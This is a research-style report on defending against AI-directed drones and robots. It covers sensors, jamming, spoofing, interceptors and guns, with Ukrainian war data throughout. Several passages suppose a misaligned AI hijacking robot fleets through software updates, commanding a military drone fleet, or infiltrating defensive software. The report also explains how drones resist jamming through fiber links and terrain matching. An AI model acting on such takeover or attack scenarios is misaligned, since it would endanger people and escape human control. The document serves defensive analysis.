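# Defending Against Physical Attacks by AI-Directed Drones and Robots

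## The attacks in question and the case for relying on defense

Counter-drone defense means finding uncrewed aircraft, stopping them, and limiting the damage from those that get through. It developed in the armed forces, and the war in Ukraine is now its largest test. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles and neutralized another 43,000 tactical drones, the small craft that units fly near the front, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

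Onboard software can now steer some drones without a pilot, as it steers cars and delivery robots on streets. This raises the question, partly military and partly about AI, of whether defenders could stop autonomous machines sent to attack people or facilities. The attacker might be a person or an AI system. Researchers who study AI risk distinguish misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Drones could be used in either case, and in ordinary war as well. Physical defense appeals to some of these researchers because the same net or gun might work in all three cases.

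### The machines

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, usually straight into the target. A simple one costs $400 and has a range of several miles, according to Houston Cantwell, a retired US general writing for the Mitchell Institute (2026), an airpower think tank. For distant targets, armies use one-way attack drones, which carry a warhead and explode on impact. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukraine by the thousands. It can carry a 100-pound warhead more than 1,000 miles, and Cantwell estimates that it costs roughly $35,000.

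There is less evidence about ground robots and driverless vehicles as weapons. A ground robot moves on wheels, tracks or legs, and the term covers anything from a warehouse carrier to an armed vehicle. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Swords and Shields* that Russia took an armed one, the Uran-9, to Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. That was an early model, so its performance is weak evidence of what a ground robot could do in 2026. A driverless vehicle is a car or truck that software drives on public roads. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), says a hijacker could use such vehicles, which carry no weapons, to cause deliberate collisions and block highways.

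The defenses armies are now buying do little against either machine. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's survey of the market for the US Congress, covers only systems that counter aircraft weighing less than 600 pounds. Most of the systems it describes, including radio jammers and small missiles, have no obvious use against a truck.

Drones differ in how much a person controls them. A pilot may fly the drone by radio from launch to impact. Some pilots now send commands through a thin fiber-optic cable that trails behind the drone, which gives them full control without a radio signal. A drone may also follow a route that an operator entered before launch, which requires no link. According to the Russian exile news site Meduza (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, both armies had until recently used machine vision at scale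 only for the last stretch of an attack, when software locks on to a target the operator has picked and steers the drone to it. In drones with the least human control, the software also picks the target. Strictly, an autonomous drone is one that navigates with onboard software and no link to an operator, whether or not it also chooses what to hit.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone whose software chose what to hit appears to have killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. In the wreckage, investigators found no antenna for receiving an operator's commands, but they did find a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer held images of the terrain and code for recognizing certain kinds of target. According to Meduza, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place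 such as a gas station, and the software then selects a target there, such as the propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, though New York Times reporters saw the minicomputers in two drones of the same kind.

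"Fully autonomous" slightly overstates the case, since on this account a person still chose the gas station. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes another partly autonomous drone, a Swedish one that selected and bombed its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. The lack of a radio link probably matters more to the defender than the lack of human judgment, because a jammer then has no commands to interrupt.

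### Who might attack, and with whose machines

In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) expect states, terrorists and criminals to use drones against US forces. Vermeer and colleagues similarly divide the potential users of hijacked robots into individuals, organized groups and states. They group a misaligned artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) with states, reasoning that it too could coordinate large-scale attacks.

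Drone attacks by humans already differ in scale. On October 17, 2023, militias with Iranian backing launched two one-way attack drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, US troops shot one down, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several of them. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine that month. There is no such record for a misaligned AI, and the size of any attack it mounted would depend on which machines it could get.

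The simplest way to get drones or robots is to buy or build them. A small group can build them from consumer parts or accept finished drones from a friendly state, as the militias did from Iran. Export controls slow this down but do not stop it. Ruberry notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available there through resale markets. States can build machines in their own factories. A misaligned AI would need money and, for now, people to assemble and launch the machines, and those people might reveal the plan.

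An attacker can also take over machines already in service. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control. This seems to be the way of acquiring hardware that best suits an AI, because it requires hacking skill rather than physical work. Many of those machines are also already inside the places a defense would guard, which changes the defender's problem.

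The owner may also hand over control deliberately. If an army gives an AI system command of a drone fleet and the system is misaligned, the army has armed a misaligned system without knowing it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, partly because governments would exempt them from safety rules (*d/acc*, 2025).

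### The vocabulary of defense

Soft kill means stopping a drone by disrupting its radio link or satellite navigation. For example, a jammer drowns out the pilot's commands and the drone flies home. Hard kill means damaging or catching the drone, as when an interceptor drone, built to chase other drones, rams it. Watling and Bronk, in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a paper for the British defense institute RUSI, argue that armies need both. Soft kill forces the attacker to use more sophisticated drones, so fewer arrive, leaving fewer for guns and missiles to stop. A drone with expensive protection against jamming is not necessarily harder to shoot down.

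Point defense covers one site or vehicle, and area defense covers a region. *Countering Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, by Shaikh and Karako for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a division of labor in which ordinary troops do point defense with guns, nets and handheld devices, while specialist units run the high-energy lasers and long-range interceptors that protect an area. The most complete system that the Congressional Budget Office priced is point defense. It would cost $74 million and guard one base measuring 5 miles by 5 miles, and a second base would need a second system.

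The interception rate is the share of attacking drones that the defense shoots down or disables. In October, Ukrainian forces destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75 percent. Leakage is the number or share of drones that get through. In October it was at most 1,614 drones, or 25 percent, because some of the drones that weren't shot down may have crashed or missed. An average rate can obscure large differences between drone types. The Armed Forces of Ukraine put the rate at 89 percent for conventional Shaheds and only 66 percent for the jet-powered version.

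The rate also depends on which drones are counted. Subtracting the 2,688 jet drones that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists for October from the 4,859 Shaheds destroyed leaves about 2,170 conventional Shaheds. The ministry's own figure for non-jet drones is 4,455 because it includes decoys and a cheaper type called the Gerbera, so a rate based on it would not be for conventional Shaheds alone.

For people on the ground, what matters most is how many drones get through. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that, in one week of late November, the defense stopped 77 percent of the jets and 91 percent of other drones. That let through 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones. The defense had stopped 66 percent of jets in October, so if that week was typical, the share getting through fell by about a third.

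The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. One in four Shaheds in the October count got through. If each one launched cost $35,000, Cantwell's figure, Russia spent about $140,000 for every drone that got through, and the balance depends on how much Ukraine spent to stop the other three. Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that autonomy could shift the balance either way, because cheap swarms may overwhelm air defenses but the same advances in software improve those defenses.

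### The argument and what it has to show

The case for relying on defense is short.

1. A physical attack needs hardware that reaches its target.
2. A defense that stops the hardware works whoever directs it.
3. So one investment would reduce the danger from misuse, misaligned AI and war together.

If this is right, defenders don't need to find out whether a given AI system is misaligned or what a stranger with a workshop intends, both of which are very hard to determine. With *d/acc*, Buterin likewise argues more generally for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge.

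The claim that an attack needs hardware is close to a truism, but it applies only to physical attacks. An AI system could do great damage through stolen passwords or persuasion without moving a machine, and interceptors would not stop that. The case for defense also assumes that the machine has to travel to its target. A Shahed drone crosses hundreds of miles of sky, where someone may see or hear it, but a cleaning robot in a hospital is already inside. Advocates of defense therefore have to show that the machines that matter most would cross air or ground that defenders watch, or find another way to secure the ones that start out inside.

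The case for relying on defense depends much more on the claim that a defense stops the hardware whoever directs it. This combines two claims, the first of which is that the defense stops the hardware at all. The Congressional Budget Office assesses that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the $74 million system. Defenses also become outdated quickly. Ukrainian military and industrial leaders cited by Cantwell say they need new defensive technology every few weeks. Felix Choussat of the Center for AI Safety accepts that states may manage to secure military bases and political offices, but doubts that they can secure a city, where people are exposed whenever they move about and buildings block the interceptors' line of sight (Choussat 2026). Anyone relying on a defense therefore has to show that few enough drones or robots would get through to the particular target, even as the attacker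 adapted and sent more. The acceptable number depends on the target, since a power station with spare transformers can withstand hits that a crowd cannot.

The other claim, that it makes no difference who is behind the attack, is false for jamming, which does nothing to a drone without a radio link. It is closer to true for guns and nets. But Cantwell's main argument for the Mitchell Institute is that point defense is not enough by itself, and that an air force must also strike the factories, launch sites and operators behind the drones. That advice depends on who the attacker is. Russia and Iran have factories to bomb, but five people in a rented garage are a matter for the police. If an AI has taken over a city's delivery vehicles, the factory that made them may belong to a local company that had no part in the attack.

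Defenders usually have only minutes to find a drone, identify it and choose a weapon, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want AI to speed up the process. That is sensible against a human enemy, but against a misaligned AI, defenders would also need assurance that the attacker cannot get into the defensive software and is not already running it.

One investment can protect against all these dangers only if their targets and machines overlap enough. Interceptors at an air base don't protect a football stadium, and a hardened radio link on a delivery robot doesn't stop a Shahed. The spending must also strengthen defenders more than attackers, which it may not do if the interceptor is itself a fast, cheap drone. Finally, defenders must be able to use the equipment where the attack happens. Pettyjohn and Campbell limited their study to operations overseas because, inside the United States, many agencies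 are involved and various legal authorities restrict how anyone may engage a drone. A country could own plenty of equipment that works well in war and still lack permission to use it at home.

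## Detecting drones and jamming them

Defenders must detect and identify a drone before they can stop it. When they detect it determines how much time they have to respond, as Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense. They often try jamming next because it uses no ammunition. Most drone defenses in 2024 were jammers, according to *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024), a survey of counter-drone methods for a US military journal.

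### What the sensors pick up

Radar sends out radio pulses and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and speed, by day or night. It usually has the longest range of any sensor, but small drones return weak echoes. Both the pulse and the echo spread out as they travel, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. If a small drone reflects a thousandth as much as a light aircraft, a radar that finds the aircraft at 100 kilometers would find the drone at only about 18 kilometers.

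Low-flying drones are also harder for radar to detect because the Earth curves away beneath the beam. With both heights in meters, a radar's horizon in kilometers is roughly 4.1 × (√antenna height + √drone height). An antenna 10 meters up could detect a drone at 1,000 meters from about 140 kilometers away, but one at 20 meters from only about 31. These distances assume flat ground. Hills also block the beam, according to a US Army air defense journal carried by DVIDS, and so do trees and buildings.

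Slow flight makes a drone even harder to detect. Radars remove echoes from the ground, known as clutter, by ignoring anything that barely moves, which can also remove a slow drone. If operators loosen the filter, the screen fills with birds and cars. Choussat writes that radar has difficulty telling the smallest drones from birds, trees and ground clutter. Some radars look for the flicker that spinning rotor blades add to an echo, but that signal is fainter still.

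A radio-frequency sensor picks up the signals passing between a drone and its pilot. It costs less than radar, and several receivers together can locate the transmitter. Kallenborn and Plichta note that it can find a drone before takeoff if the drone is already transmitting. Its range is limited, though, and it performs poorly when tracking many drones at once.

Microphones detect drones by the sound of their engines or propellers. Like radio-frequency sensors, they transmit nothing, so an attacker can't find them by their signals. They also work well against low-flying aircraft that radar misses. A single microphone gives little idea of where a drone is or how fast it is moving, so engineers compare the sound from several. The developers of one Ukrainian network planned a four-microphone unit that would give direction to within about 5 degrees, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest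 in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At 3 kilometers, 5 degrees is an error of about 260 meters, which is small enough to tell a crew where to look but too large for aiming a gun.

Cameras need a clear view, and a single camera measures distance poorly. Thermal cameras, which detect heat, work at night, but cloud and fog interfere with them. The main advantage of cameras is that a person can look at the picture and recognize a drone.

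The sensors have different weaknesses, so defenders combine them. For example, a radar detects something small and slow, a radio receiver checks whether it is transmitting, and a camera turns toward it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recommends this mix, with AI software to distinguish drones from birds.

### Ukraine's network of microphones

Ukraine built the largest known acoustic network, Sky Fortress, to find Shahed drones. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) describes microphones set in small dishes that focus sound, mounted on radio towers and telephone poles. The first units used Android phones as their computers. Machine-learning software picks out the sound of a drone, and a central computer combines the reports into a track. In Osborne's *Ukraine Achieving Low-Cost Kills Against Russia's Attack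 Drones*, General James Hecker, then the senior US Air Force commander in Europe, says that gun crews follow the track on a tablet and that conscripts can learn to use the system in a few hours.

Hecker counted 9,500 sensors in July 2024. Kaszeta gives 14,000 to 15,000 in 2026, but cautions that this number is alleged. Ukraine covers about 600,000 square kilometers, so 14,000 sensors spread evenly would stand about 6.5 kilometers apart.

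Each sensor costs $400 to $1,000, according to NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance command for Ukraine. At that price, 14,000 sensors would cost $5.6 million to $14 million. Tom Goffus, a NATO assistant secretary-general, put the cost of the whole network at just under €50 million in Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*. That higher figure, which may include communications and installation, would still buy only 5 to 13 Patriot missiles at NSATU's prices. The NSATU paper is a rough guide, since it says full coverage needs about 12,500 sensors, fewer than it says Ukraine already has.

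Hecker also reported the best-known result, that Ukrainian crews using the network shot down 80 of 84 one-way attack drones in one raid. NSATU was still citing this in 2026, but it covers only one raid, from 2024 or earlier, before jet-powered Shaheds arrived in large numbers. It also measures the whole defense, including the guns, so it doesn't show how well the microphones alone performed. Riki Ellison, who heads a missile defense advocacy group, said the network detects most of the attack drones Russia sends, but neither he nor Hecker gave a false-alarm rate.

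A trial in Lithuania may provide better evidence. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026) reports that the country is testing how well the system detects and identifies low-flying drones by their radio signals as well as their sound.

Microphones can detect drones only up to a certain height, which Goffus put at 1,000 meters. Jet-powered Shaheds can fly at 7 to 10 kilometers, according to a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee in NV's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026). Radar has a much longer horizon at such heights, so the two sensors complement each other. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defense technology, says in 24 Канал's *Полет в тишине* ("Flight in silence", 2026) that Russian jet drones now also shut off their engines just before they strike. *Silent final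 approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, thinks this may get them past some of the microphones. By then, though, the drones have usually flown a long way with their engines running.

### The time budget

Defenders must identify the object, decide what to do and act in the time available, which is the detection range divided by the drone's speed.

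The first Shaheds had propellers and flew at about 185 kilometers per hour (115 mph), according to Mukhina (*Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, 2026). Russia calls the versions it builds Gerans. The jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 kilometers per hour, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Chomsky, *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*), and the newer Geran-5 reaches 600, according to UNITED24 Media (*Geran-5*). For illustration, the table assumes that a sensor at the target detects each drone 10 kilometers away, and that identifying it and deciding what to do takes a minute.

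| Drone | Top speed (km/h) | Seconds until it arrives | Seconds left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Shahed (propeller) | 185 | 195 | 135 |
| Geran-4 (jet) | 500 | 72 | 12 |
| Geran-5 (jet) | 600 | 60 | 0 |

The Geran-4 is 2.7 times as fast as the early Shahed, but it leaves the defender about an eleventh of the time to act, because identifying the drone and deciding what to do still take a minute. To have the same 135 seconds as against the early Shahed, the defender would have to detect the Geran-4 at 27 kilometers. If software cut the minute to 10 seconds, the crew would have 62 seconds to act. That saving is the strongest practical reason for using AI to help identify drones and decide how to respond. The table somewhat understates the defender's time, since the Geran-4 maneuvers at only 300 to 400 kilometers per hour.

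A national detection network can give much earlier warning. A Geran-4 takes at least 36 minutes to cross 300 kilometers of Ukraine, which is enough time to send people to shelters and alert crews along the route. But a crew can act only once the drone is within range of the crew's weapon. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly*, from 2025, quotes the commander of a machine-gun crew near Kyiv, who says the crew has "five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy a Shahed flying at low altitude. At 400 kilometers per hour, the drone covers about 670 meters in six seconds.

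Faster drones are also harder to track accurately by sound. Sound takes almost 9 seconds to travel 3 kilometers. In that time, an early Shahed moves 450 meters and a Geran-4 moves 1.2 kilometers. Software can correct for the delay, but only if it has a good estimate of the drone's speed and course.

*Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the result as a contest over reaction time. The lower October interception rate for jets is consistent with that but doesn't prove that shorter warning was the cause, because jets are also harder for interceptor drones to catch.

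### Jamming, spoofing and takeover

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands. The drone's receiver has to pick the commands out of the noise, so what matters is which signal arrives stronger. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of distance:

jamming ÷ command signal = (jammer power ÷ pilot's transmitter power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

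If the pilot and the jammer transmit at the same power, and the drone is 4 kilometers from the pilot and 1 kilometer from the jammer, the jamming reaches the drone 16 times as strong as the pilot's signal. This favors the defender, because the drone has to fly toward the place the jammer protects and usually away from its pilot. Terrain and antennas that focus the signal can change the ratio a great deal.

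A drone that loses its link may circle to try to regain it or fly back to a set point, depending on its programming. TWZ's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* notes that in either case it can't complete an attack that needs a pilot. Handheld jammers cost the US Air Force about $30,000 each in 2017, according to Kallenborn and Plichta, and protect a small area against a single drone.

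Satellite navigation is easier to jam than a nearby pilot's signal. A receiver works out its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometers up, and those signals are so faint when they arrive that a modest transmitter can drown them out. Depending on its programming, the drone then returns to base or flies on less accurately. The loss of accuracy may save a single transformer, but a drone that misses a power station in a city can still hit people or other buildings.

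Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with false ones, so the drone calculates the wrong position and steers off course without its software detecting an error. Drones that follow a list of satellite coordinates are the most vulnerable. But the defender may not control where the drone ends up. Kaszeta mentions allegations that Russian electronic warfare has diverted Ukrainian drones into Lithuania. Jamming and spoofing also affect friendly drones, aircraft and anyone else nearby who uses satellite navigation.

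Protocol-based takeover is more precise. A protocol is the set of rules a drone and its controller use to exchange commands, and a manufacturer often uses the same one across many models. The defender's equipment recognizes the protocol and sends commands that the drone accepts as its owner's. The defender can then land the drone somewhere safe without disrupting other radios, and investigators get it intact. The equipment works only on protocols its maker has already analyzed, so it is best suited to stopping a hobbyist's drone that has strayed over an airport. It is much less useful against a drone that has a custom military link or no radio link at all.

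Wartime figures make it hard to tell how often soft kill succeeds. Janes quotes a Ukrainian account of one raid in which the defense neutralized 428 attackers, 262 of them shot down and 166 "lost". Jammers can't be credited with all 166 losses, because around half the Shahed-type drones that appeared on radar in 2025 were dummies without warheads, according to Kyiv Independent, and many of those were counted as "lost".

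### Why fiber and onboard vision resist jamming

A fiber-guided drone receives commands and sends back its camera's picture as light through a cable, so radio noise doesn't affect the signals. The pilot can be up to 40 kilometers away, according to Choussat. The spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break, but a defender can't exploit either weakness with a jammer.

Onboard vision removes the need for outside signals in a different way. Terrain matching, its use in long-range drones, works as follows:

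1. Before launch, the operator loads images of the ground along the route into the drone's computer.
2. In flight, the computer compares them with the view from the drone's camera and finds the best match.
3. The match gives the drone's position, and the computer corrects the course.

Between matches, the drone can estimate its movement with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Their errors grow over time until the next match resets them.

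Russia has installed a terrain-matching navigation system called Susanin on the Geran-4 and Geran-5, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence and Beskrestnov each described it in October 2026. The upgraded Geran-4 combines Susanin with satellite and inertial navigation, so jamming satellite signals still leaves it two ways to find its position. Beskrestnov says electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying by terrain images. That is true of jamming, but cloud, fog or fresh snow can make it hard for the camera to recognize the ground.

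A drone can also use computer vision to steer itself in the last stretch of an attack, so jamming its link after the software has locked on to the target is too late. Choussat puts the price of the lock-on module at about $500.

Choosing a target without human input is harder, though the Zaporizhzhia drone appears to have done it. Choussat wrote in July 2026 that humans still piloted most small drones because software was poor at telling a camouflaged ally from an enemy or finding an armored vehicle's weak points. As of late 2026, onboard software can navigate hundreds of kilometers without satellites, hold a lock on a target and sometimes choose one in a set area, but choosing one on a crowded battlefield remains much more difficult. That limitation does little to protect civilians, because an attacker who doesn't care whom the drone hits doesn't need software that can tell people apart.

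Defenders might try to fool the software instead. Kallenborn and Plichta cite hackers who used small stickers to make a Tesla's autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. They add that doing the same to a military drone requires precise knowledge of how its software works, which a defender is unlikely to have before the first attack.

Radio-frequency sensors can't detect a drone that sends no radio signals, but other sensors still can, because the drone reflects radar, makes motor noise and gives off some heat. A defense that relied on radio sensors and jammers could therefore neither detect the drone nor jam it. A defense that also had radar, microphones and cameras could still detect it, but would have to destroy it physically.

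Some new drones still emit radio signals, however. NV also reports that Russia has begun adding compact modems to some attack drones, which relay signals from one drone to another so that a pilot can adjust their course over Ukraine. The modems give radio sensors a signal to detect and jammers a link to disrupt, so soft kill is still somewhat useful even though a growing share of drones can fly without a link.

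### How to tell that a step is failing

Crews learn to ignore a detection system that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a base's software examines 1,000 birds a day and mistakes 1 percent of them for drones. If one real drone also arrives, 10 of the 11 alarms are false. A guard who dismisses all 11 will be right 10 times, but the one mistake can be fatal. In January 2024 a drone killed three US soldiers in Jordan and injured 40 others. US forces had detected it long before it hit, but failed to investigate and dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash", the Washington Times (2025) reports. Decoys cause a related problem, since the radar correctly detects a drone but the crew can't tell whether it is armed.

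A base can measure its false-alarm rate only if someone records what each alarm turned out to be. Such records are often missing in the United States. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Cory Siskind, whose company sells software for this purpose, as saying that US officers on recent deployments logged sightings in spreadsheets and turned them into slides each day. Siskind also says the head of US Northern Command reported one or two incursions a day at military installations, but couldn't say whether drones were becoming more common or sensors were finding more of them. The commander's uncertainty is a real problem, because better sensors raise the count even if the threat stays the same.

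The time between the first alert and the drone's arrival shows whether a sensor detected the drone too late. If the crew needs more time than that to respond, the sensor has failed even though it found the drone. An average warning time can hide this failure, because crews get long warnings of high-flying drones but almost none of low ones. In June 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman described drones flying 10 to 20 meters above the ground, and RBC-Ukraine reports that radars couldn't detect such drones in time. Defenders therefore need to record warning times separately for each height and type of drone.

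When jamming fails to stop a drone, the jammer may be on the wrong frequency or too weak, or the enemy may have destroyed it. A jammer's own signal can give away its position, and *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre actively hunt Ukrainian electronic warfare systems. The drone may also have had no link to jam. Examining the wreckage can show whether this was the case, as the missing antenna did in Zaporizhzhia, and keep the defender from buying a stronger jammer that would make no difference.

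Tests are often too easy to reveal these failures. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Pettyjohn and Campbell's study, warns that the Pentagon often assesses prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones and tests electromagnetic weapons in ways that poorly reproduce real conditions. A jammer that brings down a consumer quadcopter on a test range may do nothing to a drone guided by fiber-optic cable or terrain images.

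## Shooting drones down

When jamming can't stop a drone, defenders need to physically disable or destroy it, which is called hard kill. They can shoot the drone, ram it, burn it, overload its electronics or tangle it in a net. These weapons differ mainly in range, cost per shot and how quickly they can move to the next target.

### Guns

Bullets and shell fragments stop a drone by breaking a wing, rotor or engine, or by setting off its warhead. Aiming is the hard part, because the gunner has to aim well ahead of the drone. A shell averaging 800 meters per second takes 2.5 seconds to travel 2 kilometers. In that time an early Shahed moves about 130 meters, and a jet-powered Geran-4 at top speed moves about 350.

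Some guns, such as the Gepard, a German armored vehicle with two 35-millimeter cannons, use radar to calculate where to aim. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* describes the Gepard as highly effective against Shaheds, especially when the crew knows from outside sensors where to look. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, small teams with machine guns, shoulder-fired missiles and jammers, aim their guns by eye or through a thermal sight. A machine gun is useful out to about a kilometer, and a Gepard out to a few kilometers. A Gepard can fire a short burst and swing to another target, perhaps several times a minute. A machine gunner who has five or six seconds to hit a low-flying Shahed may get only one try.

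Some Russian drones fly as high as 5 kilometers, which UNITED24 Media says is out of reach of the guns used against them. Rounds that miss can also hit people or property when they fall. According to the Congressional Budget Office, better tracking and aiming equipment helps but makes guns more expensive and complex. Shells with a proximity fuze explode when they pass close to the drone, which makes up for some of the aiming error. Guns are therefore best suited to low-flying drones that pass close by, preferably over empty ground.

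### Missiles

A missile steers itself toward the drone and usually explodes beside it. Many small antiaircraft missiles home in on heat, and most in this class reach about 9 miles, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Larger radar-guided missiles such as the Patriot reach much farther. A battery can engage several targets within a minute, until its launchers are empty. The launcher in Rapid Sentry, a British system, holds four missiles, so shooting at a fifth drone requires a reload or another launcher. British troops used Rapid Sentry to shoot down dozens of drones in the Middle East in March 2026, according to the Royal Air Force.

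Missiles work in most weather and can catch fast, high-flying drones, but they are expensive and there are too few of them. A Patriot missile costs over $3 million and one for NASAMS, a medium-range system, slightly over $1 million, C4ISRNet reports. Even a cheap surface-to-air missile costs $20,000 to $30,000, a Ukrainian defense ministry adviser says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026). In the US war with Iran, US forces fired interceptors that cost millions at drones that can cost as little as $20,000, according to CBS News' *Why lasers, at $3 per shot, may be the next frontier*.

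Manufacturers are trying to make missiles small and cheap enough to use against drones. The Estonian company Frankenburg is aiming for a missile about 60 centimeters long at a tenth of current prices, and plans a first factory that can make 100 a day, according to *Babcock, Frankenburg plan launcher for 'smallest' anti-drone missile* (Ruitenberg, 2026). A smaller warhead would also reduce the risk to bystanders near buildings, which the Congressional Budget Office rates as high for today's missiles.

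### Interceptor drones

Ukraine's air force says interceptor drones account for one in three of the Russian air targets it destroys. Over Kyiv, they accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shahed drones shot down in February 2026, according to C4ISRNet. The interceptors cost a few thousand dollars each, and SkyFall, one Ukrainian manufacturer, says it can build 50,000 a month.

**Launch.** The interceptor's camera shows only a small patch of sky, so other sensors have to find the target first. Radar and microphones feed a shared map, and a crew near the drone's path launches the interceptor. SkyFall's P1-SUN takes off vertically, then tips forward 90 degrees to fly nose-first, DroneXL reports. It flies at about 350 kilometers per hour. The Sting, a bullet-shaped quadcopter made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, flies faster than 300 kilometers per hour and reaches targets about 25 kilometers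 away. Slower-climbing targets such as reconnaissance drones can be farther off, and winged interceptors pursue them out to 50 kilometers. Crews can also launch from the sea. Wild Hornets says a Sting flown from an uncrewed boat shot down a Shahed for the first time in April 2026, according to Janes.

**Guidance to the target.** A P1-SUN is almost twice as fast as an early Shahed and can chase it from any direction. It can't catch a Geran-4 flying at 500 kilometers per hour from behind, so it has to start ahead of the jet and meet it. A booklet from EOKHUB describes Sting crews using radar data to calculate such a meeting point. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, a slower interceptor can reach the drone only when its launch site lies within a certain angle of the drone's course, measured from the drone:

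largest angle = arcsin(interceptor speed ÷ drone speed)

An interceptor flying at 350 kilometers per hour can catch a drone flying at 500 only if it launches from within about 44 degrees of the drone's heading, measured from the drone. The time the interceptor needs to climb narrows that angle, and the drone may turn away. Early, accurate tracking is therefore more important against jets. A Ukrainian drone commander with the call sign Phoenix told C4ISRNet, "We just need better radar."

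Euromaidan Press describes an interceptor crew working in an underground bunker. The pilot flew the interceptor through its camera while two teammates managed other screens, one of them tracking the target's coordinates. The pilot detonated the interceptor when it reached the Russian reconnaissance drone, and radar confirmed the kill a few minutes later. Some pilots ram the target instead. The P1-SUN interceptor has a small charge in its nose, but its pilots say the impact alone often brings down the target.

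Against jet-powered drones, the pilot has far less time for this. Suppose the pilot first makes out the drone on a thermal camera at 500 meters. A P1-SUN chasing an early Shahed closes that distance in about 11 seconds. A P1-SUN meeting a Geran-4 head-on closes it in about 2 seconds, and if it misses, it can't turn around and catch up.

In May 2026, Sting pilots still flew the whole final approach by hand, using goggles, a thermal camera and a manual trigger, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026). The EOKHUB booklet says machine-vision tracking now helps Sting operators. With Merops, an interceptor from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, a pilot brings the drone within sight of the target and software completes the attack. DroneXL reports a 95 percent hit rate for Merops, but says Russian Shaheds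 began flying lower to counter its attacks from below and turning at random to confuse its software.

Software that coordinates a group of interceptors is much less advanced. Wild Hornets calls current swarm software primitive and ineffective in combat. Phoenix said early in 2026 that AI features were nice to have but sometimes didn't work, so pilots mostly flew by hand. The main reason to automate anyway is a shortage of skilled pilots. SkyFall's head of autonomy told DroneXL (2026) that training enough of them is the bottleneck and that existing pilots are on duty around the clock.

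Each pilot flies one interceptor at a time, and an interceptor flying at 300 kilometers per hour takes two minutes to cover 10 kilometers, so a crew can stop at most one drone every few minutes. Stopping 50 drones that arrive together would take about 50 pilots, even if nobody missed. Pilots working remotely could in principle help defend whichever city is under attack, as long as the connection holds. In April 2026, one pilot shot down two Shaheds from 500 kilometers away, according to UNITED24 Media.

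Defenders who rely on a connection to their interceptors are vulnerable to jamming, just as attacking drones are. Phoenix's unit builds its own control and video links to resist Russian jamming. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. This also cut off some Ukrainian units, and parts of the front lost the ability to intercept drones. Clouds can also hide the target from an interceptor's camera, and cold weather drains its battery.

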